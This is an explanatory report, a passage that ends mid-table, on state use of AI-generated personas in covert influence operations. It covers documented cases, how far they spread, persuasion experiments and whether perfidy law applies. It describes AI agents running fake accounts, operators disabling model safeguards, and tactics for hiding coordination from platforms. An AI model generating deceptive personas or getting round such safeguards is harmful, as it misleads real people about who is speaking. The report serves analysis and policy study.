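# Norms for state use of AI personas in information operations

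## What is an AI persona, and what would count as a norm on states using one?

An AI persona is an invented online identity whose profile, posts or conversation come wholly or partly from an AI system. Its name, face, job, home town and opinions belong to no real person. Fraudsters, marketers and states all make such identities. States use them in information operations, which are organised efforts by a state or its agents to use information to change what an audience believes or does. The audience may be voters in another country, an enemy's soldiers or the state's own citizens.

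Governments ran fake accounts by hand before language models could write for them, and for some time they used AI only occasionally. By 2026 its use was close to standard. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found some form of generative AI in every covert influence network it described. The United States is interested too, as are its adversaries. Biddle (2025) reported in *Pentagon Document* that the United States wanted machine-learning technology for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas.

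A persona differs from a deepfake of a president or a general, which uses a real person's face or voice, and from a cloned account. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes operators who copied a real activist's account to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. That is impersonation, and the person impersonated can complain. In practice, personas and impersonation can overlap. An Iranian network that Meta removed used photographs of real local people for invented nurses and researchers.

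A persona is deceptive because its speaker is false, though its posts may be true. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Meta's category of coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) covers networks of accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them, whatever they post. One Russian network that Meta took down under this policy had been promoting genuine Reuters and Politico articles, which a rule against "disinformation" would not cover.

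### Three degrees of automation

The phrase "AI-generated account" covers very different arrangements. In the simplest, AI generates the profile photo and a person does everything else. Meta calls such photos the earliest and most common use of AI in influence operations. It is hard to see why a rule should treat this kind of account differently from one with a stolen photo.

Increasingly, AI also writes the posts, while a person chooses the topics and decides what to publish. Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for elaborate accounts that combine AI-made photos, videos of the same nonexistent person, biographies and research articles. A Russian network used them to staff the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that posed as Israeli.

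In the third degree, the account itself is run by an agent, meaning an AI system that operates software and completes tasks without step-by-step instruction. US officials told *The New York Times* in September 2026 that hundreds of agents had opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with political posts, with minimal human involvement. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which reprints much of that investigation, people who knew the campaigns called them crude. They traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and two more to private Israeli companies. One of those companies, IntelEye, denies running influence campaigns. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents* (2026), its co-founder said that the work was defensive research and that the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control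 of them, though only about 1,000 worked. If so, IntelEye's agents took over accounts that somebody else had opened.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, describe similar levels, with one more at the top: swarms of agents that revise a campaign's intermediate goals as they go. They treat this top level as speculative and see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The officials' description is compatible with this, because an agent can run an account from end to end while people still decide the campaign's purpose.

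### Who seems to be speaking, and who is

How openly a state sponsors a persona varies independently of how automated the persona is. Acknowledged state media are the most open case. Anthropic found people using Claude to prepare articles and broadcast text for Sputnik and RT, outlets that the Russian state owns or funds. Readers of those outlets can at least find out who is behind them. An embassy could likewise run an AI-generated presenter under its own crest without deceiving anyone about the sponsor.

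Other sites disclose their sponsor inconspicuously. A regional news site might, for example, name a foreign ministry at the bottom of its "about" page. This formally discloses the sponsor, but someone who sees only the site's headlines in a social media feed won't see the notice. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify where the disclosure goes and whether it must also appear in social media posts.

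Further along, the sponsor disappears. The operators of a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse, which Anthropic linked to a Turkish technology company, republished articles from Chinese and Russian state-aligned media with the state attribution stripped out. False attribution goes a step beyond hiding: it supplies a wrong answer to the question of who is speaking. Meta removed a group of Russian-run Pages that posed as local Hungarian and Ukrainian media, so that a reader who grew suspicious might have blamed Ukraine. An ordinary persona usually sits somewhere between these two, since "a nurse from your town" is a false answer but an unspecific one. (US law has its own definitions of "covert action" and "clandestine military operation". Both depend on the government's intention that its role, or the operation itself, should not be apparent or acknowledged, and which definition applies affects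 who must approve the operation.)

The same material can quickly move along this range. One contractor whom Anthropic banned wrote articles for Sputnik's Spanish service and also supplied his output to a supposedly independent Telegram channel, where it passed for local commentary.

The person running the account may be a state employee, a contractor or a sympathiser. Anthropic traced three Iranian accounts to people working within or on behalf of named state propaganda institutions. OpenAI judged in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that one set of users was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a fake American policy institute that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government.

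Sympathisers' personas are harder to classify as state use. Meta linked a network that promoted support for Ukraine's military to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria but named no government, and perhaps none was involved. The same doubt arises with commercial operators. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who had commissioned the content, and found no evidence that any government directed it. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also discuss "cyborg" propaganda, in which real people knowingly pass on AI-written messages under their own names. These people's accounts are not personas, even if a ministry supplied the messages.

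### What AI adds to the fake account

The usual baseline is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) use the case to illustrate how relying on human labour makes such an operation expensive and slow, and limits its ability to try again. They also concede that the agency aimed to spread distrust as well as to persuade.

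AI lowers the cost of each additional persona. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small open-weight models running on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in the voices of assigned characters. Anyone can download and run such models without the developer seeing how they are used. The experiments do not establish what a whole campaign costs. People still have to supply platform access, local knowledge and judgement, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

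The gain in languages is clearer. The network of 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the Burke Institute's operators worked in several languages without the mistakes that used to give campaigns away. Models remain much weaker in many African languages, however. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that this weakness also hampers automated moderation, so it protects speakers of those languages less than one might hope.

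Keeping a persona consistent used to be tedious because somebody had to remember what the character had said and find more pictures of the same face. One Russian network aimed at Armenia made videos that matched its personas' profile photos, which Meta thinks would previously have required significant manual effort.

The largest difference in kind, though, is probably in conversation. A human operator can argue with only a few strangers at once, while a model can draft a fitting reply to each of a thousand and, with a stored record of the persona's past, keep the persona's story consistent. It doesn't follow that these conversations change minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but leaves their effect on public opinion in question.

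Suppose a government wants a port town in a neighbouring country to turn against hosting an allied navy. An official in its information office describes a character called Marta, a 58-year-old retired nurse who lives near the harbour. One model makes her portrait, and a second writes her biography and several weeks of posts about grandchildren, the weather and late buses. When the local newspaper publishes a story about the navy, a real resident, Tomas, comments that the ships would bring jobs. The second model receives the thread and Marta's earlier posts, and drafts a reply in which she claims to remember that the last time a fleet came, rents went up and the jobs went to outsiders. Tomas asks what year that was. The model picks a year that fits her biography, the official approves the reply, and it appears under Marta's name.

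Rents may really have gone up, but Tomas cannot know that Marta does not exist and that her memory of it was written to suit a foreign ministry. He would have seen the same thing on his screen if the official had typed every word and used AI only for the portrait, or if an AI agent had posted the reply with nobody watching.

### Four kinds of limit

A norm, in the broad sense, is a standard of conduct that others expect a state to meet and judge it by. Diplomats sometimes use the word only for voluntary expectations, but a state that runs Marta could also be subject to legally binding limits.

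Treaties bind the states that join them, and customary law grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Both bind states in their dealings with one another, and they include international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. That law allows ruses that mislead the enemy but prohibits perfidy, which means inviting an adversary to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust to kill, injure or, for some states, capture them. It applies only in armed conflict or occupation, so in peacetime Marta falls under more general rules about what one state may do to another and to the people living there.

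Domestic authorisation is a statute or internal procedure of the sponsoring state that sets who must approve an operation, whom they must inform and which audiences are off limits. A report on deepfakes in armed conflict from Brookings, a US think tank, proposes one such procedure, a "Deepfakes Equities Process" in which officials from many agencies would weigh the benefits and risks of using a deepfake against a high-profile target. The proposal concerns faked images and voices of real people, but a government could use a similar review for invented people.

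Private rules come from the companies whose services a persona needs. Platforms set terms for accounts, and AI developers for the use of their models. In principle, these rules apply regardless of borders. Meta, for example, says it removes both foreign and domestic deceptive networks. A company can delete Marta and ban the official who made her, but it can do little else to a government.

A norm can also be a political pledge, a public promise without legal force. Brookings suggests that the United States and its democratic allies consider a code of conduct for governments' use of deepfakes. A government that broke such a code would risk its reputation and perhaps its partners' goodwill. A pledge can later gain legal force if a parliament writes it into statute, and consistent practice can in time contribute to customary law if states come to regard it as obligatory.

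### Four tests for a limit

A limit of any of these kinds can look impressive on paper and leave Marta untouched. Four questions help to tell whether it would do any work:

- Does the rule cover this actor, at this moment, addressing this audience?
- Is its line clear enough for an official to know in advance which side of it a reply falls on?
- Can anyone in a position to object see a breach?
- Does anything follow from a breach?

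A norm can easily fail to cover an operation, because operators can often choose their circumstances. A rule for soldiers may not apply to a marketing firm, and a rule against targeting a country's own citizens does not protect Tomas, who is a foreigner. An AI company's terms lose their force when the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware, because no company can then shut the system down.

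How clear a norm is depends partly on its wording. Brookings wants its review process to ensure that governments use deepfakes "responsibly", which states an aim but leaves officials to decide which uses qualify. Meta's definition is much more usable because it is based on coordination and false identity. But it refers to networks, and Marta might be the only persona her ministry runs on the platform, so it is unclear whether the definition covers her.

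How much of an operation someone can see depends on their position. Tomas sees a comment. The platform also sees how the account behaves and which others it resembles, and an AI developer may see the drafts being written if the operator uses a model that the developer hosts. Anthropic broke up several operations at that stage, before they had built an audience. Almost nobody outside the government sees whether a minister signed the approval. This is a problem for proposals that would allow AI-written posts under human control and forbid autonomous ones, because the public evidence can be identical in both cases. Such a rule might still restrain an honest ministry, but a foreign government could hardly check whether it was being followed.

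Consequences range from a deleted account through public exposure to sanctions or a legal claim by another state, and the milder ones are much easier to impose. Exposure can backfire, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome it, since the news that fake people are everywhere also spreads confusion. Deletion deprives the sponsor of one persona, a smaller loss now than when a member of staff had to spend months building it.

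## Which states have used AI personas, and with what effect?

Almost everything the public knows about state AI personas comes from the companies whose services the operators used. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has the longest-running tally. Since it began publishing such reports in 2017, Meta has removed 53 covert networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. Those totals include networks that predate AI personas. They are also based on where the operators were, which doesn't establish who paid them.

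Applying a norm on states requires knowing who paid for a persona. A ministry may run one itself or hire a firm to do it, but an account that praises the ministry may have no connection to it.

### State bodies

The strongest links to a government come from Iran. Anthropic tied three accounts to three institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is under the culture ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room out of a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization. Investigators had to infer little because the users, although they used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, repeatedly named their employers, locations and roles in conversation with the model.

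Much of the work the Iranian operators wanted from Claude was office work: doctrine manuals, target databases, posting schedules and systems of personas, in six languages with a plan for twenty. The Mashhad group ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh (Catapult), where dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reporting in the voices of personas with no visible link to them. The group paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic also saw channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards passing material to Persian speakers in Iran, so the Iranian programmes addressed Iranians as well as foreigners.

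The United Arab Emirates appears in the same set of cases. Anthropic linked one user's operation, with high confidence, to Emirati government officials. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood, set up a front group that copied a real Swiss organisation's identity, and ghost-wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The instructions required that neither speech mention the UAE. (Anthropic's overview describes ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session, while the case study says the company could not confirm that it reached its intended audience.)

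A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary group Wagner created in 2017. Anthropic connected this user to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly took over in late 2023. The false identity was mostly that of an institution, since contracts, scripts and posts all presented the foreign-run operation as a local newsroom.

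There is less evidence about particular Chinese state bodies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who repeatedly used the vocabulary of China's public security system in their requests. One referred to the accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The users asked for cartoons that criticised American policy and showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

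The agent-run campaigns of September 2026 are the most automated yet attributed to states. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in *The New York Times*, reported that the operators used Chinese open-weight models and, in most cases, switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating a fake account. According to Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026), an Israeli account of the investigation, the Iranian network posed as American citizens.

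The attribution to China and Iran rests largely on US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly, so readers have to take much of it on trust. It came only a month after Meta wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale. Both statements can be true if the campaigns were early experiments, which would also explain why people familiar with them called them crude.

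### Firms that work for governments

In June 2026, OpenAI exposed a Chinese contractor whose work illustrates the services a government can buy. Its clients were probably provincial governments. Its staff wrote short comments in English blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, which appeared on X beside links to genuine news stories about the power grid. A work report that they asked ChatGPT to polish recommends building believable "daily life" personas on Facebook, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity to hide the coordination from the platform.

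The operators used some of their personas to target one person, a YouTuber and former Chinese police officer who now lives in the United States. Posing as Chinese immigrants there (students, mothers, clerks, investors), they drafted messages encouraging the YouTuber to talk about American policy failures. If this had worked, a real influencer would have spread the criticism to real followers. OpenAI had apparently not seen this tactic before. The company has an obvious interest in a campaign against its own industry, but it did not exaggerate the effect and reported no evidence of meaningful spread.

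Russia's operations are harder to classify as public or private, because a persona can easily be two or three steps away from any official. The Moscow city government founded ANO Dialog, a non-profit, in 2019. Meta attributes to it a network that promoted the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. One of the network's personas, probably AI-generated, was "Ani, 25", who claimed to live between Berlin and Yerevan and to offer honest opinions about Armenia. Dialog ran another campaign with a Russian public relations firm, and it has outsourced work to a contractor that also served Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign that Meta links to the company Social Design Agency.

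This market was already visible in 2025. GBH (2025), a public broadcaster in Boston, quoted OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo on a China-linked operation that had used ChatGPT to write what looked like its own marketing materials, which advertised fake social media campaigns and social engineering to recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that resumed after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier and targeted Africa and the UK. It tried to make its videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this mixing of models as increasingly common, so a ban by one developer may remove only part of an operation.

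### Clients whom nobody has identified

In several of the largest cases, investigators found the firm and never found the customer.

The platform behind Malaysia Pulse was traced to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. According to Anthropic, the platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, each with a warm-up period to make it look real, and used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account. The operators also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. The evidence doesn't establish that the government was the client, since the request for views could also have come from an admirer of the prime minister or a salesman who wanted to impress the regulator.

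It is similarly unclear whether a government hired LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind the 70 fake news sites and their 8,913 articles. The agency supported the sites with 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters. Anthropic found it rewriting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which suggests it was working for money rather than a political cause. The strongest evidence of a customer is a group of 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles on that conflict within three minutes of each other, but neither the articles' slant nor their timing establishes that a government paid.

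Meta took down a network of 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts that originated in Israel, and judged it to be influence-for-hire for several distinct clients. The network criticised candidates ahead of France's 2026 municipal elections, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, ran partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and used a few bots to target the New York mayoral race. No single government's foreign policy would explain these targets. The operators used a method they called "Mother-Child", in which main accounts published posts and clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments underneath so that more people would see the posts.

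IntelEye, founded by former employees of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, disputes that it belongs among these cases. Its agents ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, and The Jerusalem Post reports that they posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israel's elections. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, says this was defensive research. Posting on both sides would fit either an experiment or a product demonstration, and the real people who read the comments had not agreed to take part in either.

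Two operations from October 2026 are unusual because their country of origin is fairly clear but it is unclear who directed them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented Western journalists, seven by the count in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), and placed nearly 100 articles under their names.

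The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", ran a false think tank called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its operators seem to have controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how they recruited real people in the region, who did research for the centre and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) discusses a possible connection to the network that Yevgeny Prigozhin, Wagner's founder, once ran.

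### How far the operations spread

Investigators usually use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised for Brookings in 2020, to grade how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation either reaches new communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without leaving its own community. A Category Three operation appears on several platforms and reaches new communities. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media pick up its material, and Category Five when prominent people amplify it. Category Six requires a real-world consequence, such as a change of policy or a call to violence.

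*OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (Dark Reading, 2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above Two. The October 2026 cases scored Four and Five. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that these are the first campaigns OpenAI has considered high-impact.

| Operation | Traced to | Category | Source |
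|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on US technology policy | A Chinese contractor; a second group of unknown institution | 1 | OpenAI |
| 70 false news sites | LKM, France; clients unknown | 2 | Anthropic |
| Malaysia platform | BBS Bilisim, Istanbul; client unknown | 2 | Anthropic |
| "Cognitive warfare" programmes | Three Iranian state institutions | 3 | Anthropic |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the UAE | 3 | Anthropic |
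| Radio Lengo Songo | A Russian operator tied to Politology | 4 | Anthropic |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran; institution unknown | 4 | Johnson |
| Dark Clark | Russia; institution unknown | 5 | Johnson |

The companies rate the campaigns they discover, and they don't always follow the original definitions. Anthropic put the Emirati campaign in Category Three because it ran on several social media platforms, but under Nimmo's definitions that only qualifies it for Category Two. Anthropic also put an automated fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three, though it found no evidence that the content had reached an audience beyond the accounts that carried it. A difference of one category between two cases therefore means little, but the rise from Two to Five is harder to dismiss.

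AI-written content seems to have had little to do with that rise. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to make some forgeries, including fake leaked documents. But unwitting local staff produced much of what the think tank published, and the campaign's reach came from people and news outlets that already had an audience. Radio Lengo Songo had been broadcasting for years before anyone there used Claude. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content by FM radio, satellite or television.

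Some claims of success also come from the operators, who have an incentive to exaggerate their results to a boss or client. According to the Malaysia platform's own dashboard, it generated millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify this figure.

Elaborate personas, meanwhile, seem to have achieved very little on their own. The Burke Institute, the false Israeli think tank, had the full set of AI-made analysts with matching photos, videos and research papers, and its operators spent about $6,400 on advertising. Meta counted roughly 200 followers for its Facebook Pages and 200 for its Instagram accounts. The institute's website also gave it away to anyone who checked. Fortune (2026) found that it listed experts who had died before its founding, and a living author who did not know that the site was using her name. (The institute insists that it is a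 legitimate think tank.)

By contrast, freelancers in France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, built Pages with local branding, drew people in with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, and only then added political posts. About 184,200 accounts followed those Pages. In the United States, an Iranian network of just 31 Instagram accounts collected 79,400 followers with invented students and designers who managed meme accounts. Meta found generative AI in all these networks, so its use can't explain why one had 200 followers and another had nearly a thousand times as many. Follower counts are also a poor measure of effect. The Israeli network's 248,000 Instagram followers, for example, may include some of its own bots.

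### Conversation in the laboratory

The Breakout Scale does not measure persuasion, and a post that a million people scroll past may change fewer minds than a single private conversation. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), published in *Science*.

"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that no model had tried to persuade. Across 707 political issues, the average set-up moved opinion by about 9 points. The most persuasive combination of methods moved it by about 16 points,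 and by 26 among people initially opposed to the statement. Conversation was roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive than a static AI-written message, and somewhat over a third of the effect remained a month later.

How the researchers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more persuasive.

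These are large effects by the standards of political persuasion. A foreign ministry that could get the same result from every voter in Marta's port town would have a powerful tool, but it would first have to get those voters into a conversation. Hackenburg's participants had signed up for a study and gave the model several minutes of attention. Tomas, who didn't sign up for anything, can stop reading after one line, and most people who see the thread will never reply. The Chinese contractor ordered short comments, which don't have room for the many facts that worked best in the experiments. The Israeli network used comments to make its main accounts more visible, not to argue.

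The experiments may also overstate the effect, because they recorded opinions immediately after a one-sided conversation, whereas a voter goes on to hear from neighbours, newspapers and the other campaign. But they could understate the danger in other ways. Each participant had one conversation with one model, while Marta can come back every week for a year. Tomas may trust her, as a retired nurse from his own town, more than he would trust a chatbot. Even if her invented biography makes her arguments little more persuasive, it might be the reason he answers her.

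### Swarms, and the operations nobody has caught

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, expect swarms of AI agents with lasting identities and memories to coordinate towards a goal, vary their wording, and adjust to people's reactions across several platforms with little supervision. Such a swarm could influence people without winning any arguments, because people judge what is normal partly by what others around them appear to believe. A few hundred fake residents could make a fringe opinion look like a town's settled view. Experiments that pair one person with one chatbot cannot measure how well this would work.

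The agent-run campaigns of September 2026 had some of these features, since the agents opened accounts and coordinated their messages without much help. But there is no evidence that they fooled a community, and by Sellek's own account, IntelEye's agents were not very successful even at boosting engagement. The Jerusalem Post quotes Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University, who expects agent-led campaigns to become more common because agents can both pass for human users and work at scale. That is plausible, but so far only a few crude precursors of the predicted swarm have appeared.

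The low reach of most known operations is less reassuring than it looks, because exposed operations are a biased sample. Some failed because a company caught them early, so their results don't show what they would have achieved if left alone. On the other hand, Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, which probably makes the typical operation look more sophisticated than it is.

The AI developers' reports also miss operations that run on open-weight models. OpenAI points out that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese models, so the ChatGPT accounts OpenAI banned may be a poor guide to what China does. American companies also produced most of this record. Neither Anthropic's nine cases nor Meta's list for the half-year includes an operation from the United States, although platforms have removed fake accounts linked to the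 US military in the past. Outside researchers sometimes find networks themselves, as the Canadian group Citizen Lab did with the one it named PRISONBREAK.

The cases are not independent. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after a tip from OpenAI, and Anthropic found a Kenyan operation the same way. Counting each company's report as a separate confirmation would overstate the evidence.

A very large campaign would be difficult to hide because its reach would attract investigators, but quiet persuasion is harder to detect. Followers of an Iranian opposition movement used Claude to impersonate an activist and talk privately with his contacts. Those conversations would never show up in a count of followers or shares. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two based on its public outlets. Nobody outside the operation knows whether the private conversations changed anyone's mind.

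## When does a fake persona break the law of war's ban on perfidy?

Even during a war, the ban on perfidy would be too narrow to cover most of the personas that companies have exposed, including Iran's invented journalists. It is still the obvious place to look for a legal limit on AI personas, because the law of war treats perfidy as a serious crime and pretending to be a civilian is one of its standard forms.

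### The elements of Article 37

The modern rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary "by resort to perfidy", which it defines as inviting the adversary's trust in a legal protection with intent to betray that trust (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*).

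*Perfidy and ruses of war*, by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, divides the rule into four conditions. An operation has to meet all of them:

1. It relates to a protection that the law of war itself provides. A moral duty, or a protection under some other body of law, is not enough.
2. It invites the adversary's confidence in that protection. He may come to believe that he is safe, for instance because a truce is in force, or that he must hold his fire, for instance because the people in front of him are surrendering.
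3. The deceiver intends to betray that confidence.
4. The adversary dies, suffers injury or (on a disputed view) falls into captivity as a result.

The need for a physical result is easy to overlook because it appears in the treaty's prohibition of perfidy but not in its definition. So a fake surrender that hurts nobody is perfidy, but Article 37 does not prohibit it. Damage to property or data doesn't meet the requirement. If a persona persuaded a supply clerk to open a file that wiped an army's fuel records, the damage could be serious, but nobody would have broken this rule.

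The treaty gives four examples of perfidy: feigning surrender or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce; feigning wounds or sickness; feigning civilian status; and feigning protected status with the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state. It permits ruses of war, which don't invite the enemy to rely on protection under the law of war. Its examples of ruses are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, and most AI personas are used to spread misinformation.

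A ruse can be as deadly as perfidy. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*. In May 2021 the Israeli military reportedly spread false information that its troops were advancing into Gaza, to lure Hamas fighters into their tunnels and attack them there. The fighters acted on the lie and were exposed to attack as a result, but it was a ruse rather than perfidy because it didn't lead them to believe the law would protect them in the tunnels.

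### Custom, crime and the dispute over capture

Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, but customary law still binds them where it applies. *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012), a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, finds that ruses are lawful in both international and internal conflicts as long as they break no rule of international humanitarian law (IHL). According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, Rule 65 of the same study prohibits killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy in both kinds of conflict.

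Criminal law is narrower. The University of Nottingham's *Killing or wounding treacherously individuals belonging to the hostile nation or army* is named after an offence in the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. In international conflicts, that wording covers enemy civilians as well as soldiers. In an internal conflict, the victim must be a "combatant adversary", which means anyone fighting for the other side, according to a commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, an online legal resource on international crimes. A prosecutor must also prove that the accused exploited the victim's mistaken belief to kill or wound him. It is hard to predict how strictly judges would apply this, since the Case Matrix Network found no international case law on the crime. There is some national precedent in a 1972 ruling by Nigeria's Supreme Court that rebels must not feign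 civilian status while engaging in military operations.

The Rome Statute leaves out capture, and the United States thinks customary law does too. This view has some historical support. In 1907 states outlawed only treacherous killing and wounding, and *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş, 2025) recounts that the ban on capture was added later. The US Defense Department's manual, which CCDCOE quotes, leaves open whether a force may feign legal protection to capture enemy personnel. The ICRC takes the opposite view. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, Lieber Institute, 2026) names Israel as another state that disputes how much harm the rule requires.

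State practice doesn't settle whether customary law bans capture by perfidy. Colombian forces once freed hostages from the FARC guerrillas by feigning a protected status, and captured two guerrillas in the process. Governments, human rights organisations and the ICRC almost universally accepted the operation. Their acceptance is some evidence against a customary ban, though they may simply have been glad that the hostages were free. Until states agree, the same persona can be unlawful for one government and arguably lawful for another. A party to the Protocol would breach Article 37 if it used an invented truce negotiator to lure an enemy officer to a meeting where soldiers took him prisoner. An American operator could argue that the customary rule on perfidy doesn't cover capture.

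### Why most false civilians are lawful

The treaty lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy, and nearly every persona feigns it. Suppose the ministry that invented Marta goes to war with Tomas's country and keeps using her account to post about rents, late buses and the uselessness of the navy. Each post might seem to be an act of perfidy.

A fake persona doesn't break the ban merely by resembling one of the examples of perfidy, because the examples illustrate the definition and do not replace it. In a typical violation, a fighter dressed as a farmer approaches a checkpoint. The soldiers lower their rifles because they may not shoot civilians, and he kills them with a gun hidden under his coat. His disguise works only because the soldiers obey the law. Jackson, in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, counts posing as a civilian or medical professional to kill or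 wound among the most egregious violations.

Marta has no body to shoot at, so nobody has to decide whether to spare her. Tomas takes her for a neighbour, and his mistake wins her arguments a hearing, but it doesn't lead him to think that the law protects him or restrains him. Nobody comes to physical harm through it either. (Her nursing career makes no difference. She is retired, and a nurse who complains about the rent is not claiming the protection that the law gives to medical personnel.)

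This suggests how a persona could become perfidious. It would have to persuade the target to spare someone or something else, such as a convoy, or to believe himself safe when he isn't, and a physical attack would then have to exploit that belief. Article 44 of the Protocol fits this reading, because it requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack or a military operation preparatory to one. An officer who types Marta's complaints is doing neither. This is less clear when the conversation is itself a step towards a strike.

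Some lawyers regret how narrow the rule has become. *Law-of-War Perfidy* argues that twentieth-century treaties turned a widely understood word for betrayal of trust into a technical term and lost much of the spirit of the older custom, and that the resulting prohibition does not adequately protect good faith between enemies. An older and broader rule might well have covered more personas, but it would have been difficult to reconcile with the treaty's express permission for misinformation, and officials could hardly have known in advance which lies it forbade.

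### Six personas in a war

The ministry could use many kinds of persona against the enemy's soldiers. Here is how Article 37 applies to six of them:

| Persona | Does the target rely on a legal protection? | Does physical harm follow? | Verdict under Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserter who spreads gloom | No | Perhaps indirectly | Lawful ruse |
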